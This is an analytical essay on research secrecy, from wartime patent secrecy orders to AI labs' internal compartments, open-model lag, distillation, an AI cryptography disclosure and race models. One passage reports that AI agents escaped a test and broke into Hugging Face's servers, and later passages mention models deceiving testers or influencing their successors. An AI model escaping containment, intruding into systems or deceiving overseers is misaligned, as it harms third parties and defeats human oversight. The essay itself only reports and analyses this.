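
Gross found no such effect for contractors in the war research programme, possibly because they could ask permission to share secret inventions, particularly with military suppliers. He also found none when he looked only at firms citing their own patents. This result bears most directly on a secret's owner, and it goes against Wiener, since firms apparently kept building on what they knew. But firms rarely cited themselves, so Gross could easily have missed a small effect. He also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after 1945.

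The orders did hurt the inventors commercially. Firms that received many of them moved their patenting into other fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without a government customer suffered most. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary chemical patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. These firms had lost the chance to sell their inventions, which is a different problem from scientists being unable to talk to one another.

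Gross found that new terms from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after the secrecy orders ended. The orders apparently kept the inventions from the public, though we can't infer from this what foreign governments knew.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) found larger losses from peacetime secrecy. *Do patents enable disclosure?* examined orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the study counted citations to the earlier inventions on which it had built. It matched each of these with similar inventions that had attracted the same number of citations but had led to an ordinary patent. When an order lasted more than three years, the earlier invention received about 41 per cent fewer citations during the secrecy, and 45 per cent fewer when the count extended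 to five years after publication. With a different statistical model, the shortfalls were 29 and 33 per cent.

They also checked orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect. These orders should have had none, because the Patent Office published nothing before it granted a patent, which usually took about two years. This makes it less likely that the inventions behind secret patents were simply less promising. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found evidence against another explanation, that firms in sensitive fields kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The drop was larger among firms that did no research for the Defense Department, and these firms had less reason to expect a secrecy order.

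These results support Wiener if we ask about a country's science, as he did. When a secret radar patent prevents another American firm from inventing something, the United States loses an invention. A company that keeps a secret may not count this as a loss, because the inventor it holds back may be a competitor.

The First World War provides evidence about scientists who are cut off from others' research. The war and the subsequent boycott of German and Austrian scientists delayed foreign journals and split international conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, collected papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall disproportionately, so most scientists were probably unaware of the new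 research rather than refusing to cite it.

They then compared fields that had depended on the best foreign work with those that had depended on work at home. American biochemists, who had relied on research from the enemy camp, published about 30 per cent less than American biologists after 1914, relative to their earlier output. The most productive scientists lost the most. Their study was of a breakdown in exchange between countries, but scientists in a compartment similarly lose access to good work they would have used. A country that stops publishing but still reads foreign journals avoids this loss, at least until other countries stop publishing too.

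### When nobody can object

Secrecy can also let bad projects continue, because outside critics can't point out mistakes in a design they haven't seen. Galison (2004), in *Removing Knowledge*, lists military programmes that he thinks open review would have stopped, including a nuclear-powered aeroplane and an X-ray laser. The Navy spent about $2.7 billion on the secret A-12 attack aircraft, which never worked. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight, though, and governments also waste money on projects that aren't secret.

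In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by Frederick Seitz, who with Bethe had forecast the Soviet bomb, advised that there was far too much secrecy. It preferred even one-sided disclosure to the existing system. According to Galison, the task force argued that secrecy had failed to stop other countries from getting hydrogen bombs, while the United States led in fields where it had opened up research, such as computers and transistors. The comparison is suggestive, but computers and transistors also had large civilian markets, which hydrogen bombs lacked.

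The Department of Energy, which took over responsibility for American nuclear weapons, classifies most information about them as soon as anyone writes it down. It makes an exception for new ways of separating uranium, which stay unclassified until they show a reasonable prospect of producing useful quantities. Galison explains that the department needs universities and industry to develop these methods. The department therefore accepts that some nuclear research goes better in the open, although by the time it classifies a method, many outsiders already know how to work on it.

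### Secrecy inside AI companies

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, face the same choices. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restricted information about new projects to selected staff, a practice it called tenting. When the company was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. Some employees told the newspaper that the rules could make work difficult for certain teams. The newspaper had reported in April that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important.

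The staff complaints fit Wiener's account, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much such rules slow a company's research. OpenAI released o1 before its rivals had anything similar, but, as with the Manhattan Project, this doesn't show how quickly it would have finished without the tents. A six-month wait before publication should slow a company's own scientists very little, because they can read the paper in the meantime. The company might lose recruits, though, since many researchers want to publish.

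In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' differing account. That July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Korbak said his managers blamed the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believed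 the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say publicly what the three had disclosed, so an outsider can't tell whose account is right. The researchers also feared that the affair had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, secrecy could do more harm even if the written rules stayed the same. Wiener mentions that wartime scientists went on discussing their work "quite illegally", and such talk makes compartments less harmful than they would be if everyone followed the rules. People who fear for their jobs will do less of it. In safety work, the result might be an unnoticed danger, as at Oak Ridge, rather than a slower project.

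### Counting both delays

Wiener's remarks on ciphers suggest judging secrecy by how much it delays the secret's owner, as well as by whether the secret lasts as long as it is useful. An order to a small unit in combat is out of date within an hour or two. It hardly matters if the enemy can read it after three hours, but the officer who receives it needs to read it in about two minutes. The plan for a whole battle needs a stronger cipher, but Wiener writes that a cipher that took the officer a day to unravel might do more harm than a leak.

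Wiener doesn't work this out for research, but secrecy lengthens a lead by the delay it causes the rival minus the delay it causes the owner. In an invented example, a company would finish a new technology in 24 months without secrecy and its rival in 30, a lead of six months. Secrecy delays the company by eight months and the rival by twelve, so the company finishes in 32 months and the rival in 42. The company's lead grows by four months, to ten, but it gets the technology eight months later.

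Whether that is a good trade depends on what the lead is for. A company that wants time to test a product before a competitor releases one may accept the trade. A government at war may need a weapon by a certain date, and then the eight months matter more than the four. The Manhattan Project's scientists thought they were racing Germany, so they had good reason to prefer open discussion at Los Alamos despite some risk from spies.

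The calculation should also treat each rule separately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's ban on publication delays the rival by nine months and the company by one, while its internal compartments delay the rival by another three months and the company by another seven. The totals are the same as before, twelve months for the rival and eight for the company. But the compartments shorten the company's lead by four months. If the company abolished them and kept the ban on publication, secrecy would gain it eight months instead of four.

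## What does the argument imply for AI companies that race in secret?

A ban on publication does more good than harm only until rivals find the withheld method themselves, and Wiener expected them to find it soon. He died in 1964, so applying his argument to frontier AI companies extends it. But these companies release new models every few months, which provides far more evidence about how quickly rivals catch up than the few countries that built the bomb did.

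### How long an AI lead lasts

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only as a service, with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that puts models from different years on one scale, and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open one. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month before, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

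The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's capability θ and each task's difficulty δ by fitting the test results to a formula in which a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds.

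DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI works for one side in this race, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some were not public, so developers could not have prepared for those. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to what the model could do on unfamiliar work.

A rival can be close in general and well behind in the skill a government most wants to protect. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking skills alone at six to seven months. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. Yet it scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while top American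 models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

A lead of three to eight months is far shorter than the four years between the American and Soviet bombs. But these measurements start from a model's release, and the company may have had the model for months by then. A rival can also reach the same score by a different method, so the lag doesn't measure how long any one secret lasts.

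### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) explained in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Its charts showed that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, with similar scores in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had trained them.

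This looks like Wiener's prediction come true in four months instead of a few years, except that OpenAI had revealed more than the fact that it could be done. Its announcement also disclosed the approach, as the Smyth Report had for the bomb, so competitors knew to spend money on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

DeepSeek also built on published research, including its own. In February 2024, seven months before o1, the company described the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. Outsiders don't know how much of the work on R1 was under way before OpenAI's announcement, so judging by the 130 days may overestimate the value of knowing that a solution existed.

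DeepSeek still had to discover what worked. In one experiment, it rewarded an existing model mainly for correct final answers, which a program could check. The model's success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching systematically through possible steps, as many people had guessed OpenAI did, but neither worked well enough to keep. Moonshot published a method similar to DeepSeek's successful one in the same week. DeepSeek's failed attempts and the timing of the two publications are good evidence of independent rediscovery, or at least of the kind Wiener called "quasi-independent".

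Another possible cause is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it used contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Copying o1's reasoning would have been hard, since OpenAI hid it. And a reward for correct answers teaches a model something it doesn't get from imitation. Distillation may have improved the model DeepSeek started from, but it doesn't explain the jump in the mathematics scores well.

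R1 matched o1 on tests, but that does not mean it matched o1 as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. They contrast it with the Chinese models of summer 2026, which they think can do much of the work that companies pay Anthropic for. Their claim about R1 is too sweeping, but it is a fair warning against reading too much into the 130 days.

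Within a week of DeepSeek publishing its method, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a very small model that learned an arithmetic game, using less than $30 of computing. The comparison is rough because their task was much easier. Still, knowing the method clearly helped a great deal, even though people had already known for four months that one existed.

### Distillation and computing power

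On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several.

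Neither side has published enough to settle how much distillation contributes, but it gets around secrecy about methods because the copier needs only the model's answers, which the company sells. The company would have to stop selling the answers to keep them secret. The United States faced a similar choice with the bomb, because it could not use the bomb and still keep it hidden. A company can instead look for suspicious customers and block them, but a determined competitor can open new accounts.

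Distillation doesn't supply the chips to train and run a model. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. They then used sales estimates to infer which Huawei chips were inside. They estimated that the centre has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

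A government can restrict chips even when everyone knows what they are for, as it could with fissile material in the atomic age, but chips are easier to obtain. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside the country. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists these rentals, smuggling and distillation as the American sources of China's progress. Washington and the American companies moved against all three in November 2026. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most.

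A leak can also lower this barrier without removing it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI models cheaper to train or more capable, so a company that learns one needs fewer chips for the same result. A thief who copies trained model weights avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

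Wiener built his argument on codebreaking, so his point about knowing that a solution exists applies almost literally here, though neither company mentions him. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Until December, someone who failed could reasonably conclude that there was no weakness to find, but now they have reason to try again. Soviet physicists had largely believed a bomb was possible before Hiroshima, but few people expected serious mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that had survived for decades, so this news should change more minds.

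The announcement also narrows the search for the weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the new American post-quantum standards, which specialists designed to resist future quantum computers, and urged everyone to adopt those standards. The standards replace only certain kinds of cryptography, chiefly those that let strangers agree on a secret key or sign a message, so the weaknesses probably lie there. Readers also learned that AI models could find such weaknesses, and that two companies had done so within months. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. If they had, that would be stronger evidence that a third company could find them too.

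The companies had to reveal that a weakness existed because organisations won't replace their cryptography without a reason. They also pointed out that labs outside America are doing research too. If others are likely to find the weaknesses anyway, keeping them secret gains little and leaves the public unprotected for longer.

The main fact was also already public by then. On 2 December three federal agencies had announced that "American SI [superintelligence] companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in use. In their joint notice the agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency separately called the discoveries a significant threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and *The world is not ending*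 (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an effort to calm people.

The companies had a good reason to withhold the methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. The two companies will be ready in time if a rival needs eight months to build a model that can repeat the discovery, but not if it needs three. Either way, a published method would let attackers start at once. Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July it had described its attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected any system in use.

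### What to keep secret

Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights. Wiener thought it hopeless to keep laws of nature secret because anyone can study nature, but no one can discover another company's weights that way. A rival must spend a great deal to train a comparable model, while a thief pays only to copy the original. Leaked weights are most dangerous when they reach people who could never have trained the model themselves, and no one can recall weights once they are on the internet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the risk from malicious people, for example by helping them make biological weapons.

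Algorithmic secrets are closer to Wiener's laws of nature, since other researchers can rediscover them. The best argument for guarding them is that a lead gives a company time to test its model. A company that is six months ahead can test for three months and still finish first, while one with no lead has to choose between testing and winning. This helps only if the company uses its lead for safety, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which players ran governments and AI companies. The players running companies usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Games are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what companies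 will do, but these players evidently didn't expect companies to be able to keep their secrets.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew the same lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argued in 2022 that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Ord concluded that researchers should not put off safety work in the hope of a quiet period just before they have powerful AI. A company can accept this argument and still guard its secrets well, while planning as if they will leak.

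Other critics of secrecy care less about methods than about what the models can do. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secretly developing AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. He warned that a few insiders, under pressure to win, would decide whether the system was safe, and most of the world's experts could not check their reasoning. Those insiders might also gain enormous power before anyone outside knew enough to object. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company can use its best model internally for months, including to build the next one, while most outside scrutiny begins only at release. If that model had harmful aims, it could influence its successors before outsiders knew it existed.

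Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. According to Hatz, they argued in 2021 that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust rivals need to cooperate. A government that cannot see what a rival is building has to guess, and will tend to overestimate it.

Wiener did not distinguish these two kinds of openness. Publishing a method helps a rival build the technology. Disclosing that a model can break into computers, or that it deceived its testers, mostly helps people protect themselves, although it also shows rivals what is possible. A company can disclose such findings without publishing its methods, and the cryptography statement comes close to doing this. A company can also tell a regulator or an outside evaluator things that it keeps from competitors, as Apollo recommends for internal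 use of AI. Findings and methods are not always easy to separate, since an evaluator may need technical details to judge a danger, and OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed was partly over what staff may tell an outside evaluator. But much of the apparent conflict between security and openness disappears once people specify what a company should disclose and to whom.

### Whether openness calms a race

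Companies race when they develop a technology faster than they otherwise would, for fear that a rival will develop it first. If rivals race because they imagine the worst about each other, telling them the truth might slow them down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached the opposite conclusion with a simple mathematical model.

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At full enmity, *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

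Suppose two teams both know that one leads by Δ, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 0.4.

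Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know every team's capability, only their own, or none at all. They found that the danger rises as teams know more. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, the equations give an average chance of disaster of zero if the teams know neither capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

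For example, a team with a capability of 1.6 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it learns that the rival is at 1.3, its lead is only 0.3 and it cuts safety to 0.3. If it learns that the rival is at 0.1, it chooses to be completely safe. Learning a rival's capability makes a team more careful if it is far ahead and less careful if it isn't, and in this model the lost safety does more harm on average than the added safety prevents.

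No real company can choose to be ignorant of its own capability, so the relevant increase is from 33 to 42 per cent. The model provides a stronger case against publishing methods. Publication would help the follower catch up, and at full enmity, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 0.7 to 0.9. But the model treats enmity as fixed. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that secrecy destroys trust, openness about capabilities might lower enmity, and halving enmity would reduce the risk by more than the extra knowledge raises it. The model also leaves out governments, which might stop a dangerous project if they knew about it, and it assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which frontier labs don't know.

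Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) revisited the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a model in which luck also helps decide who wins. They found that knowing a rival's capability can reduce the danger as well as increase it, depending partly on how much luck affects the outcome. Close races remain a general worry, and Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose model Hatz also reviews, likewise found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous.

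Today's leading AI companies are closely matched, and they largely know it, because outsiders test each new model soon after its release. Further disclosure would mainly cover unreleased models. A company might learn from it that the rival it fears is far behind, as the German bomb project was, or that the two are level.
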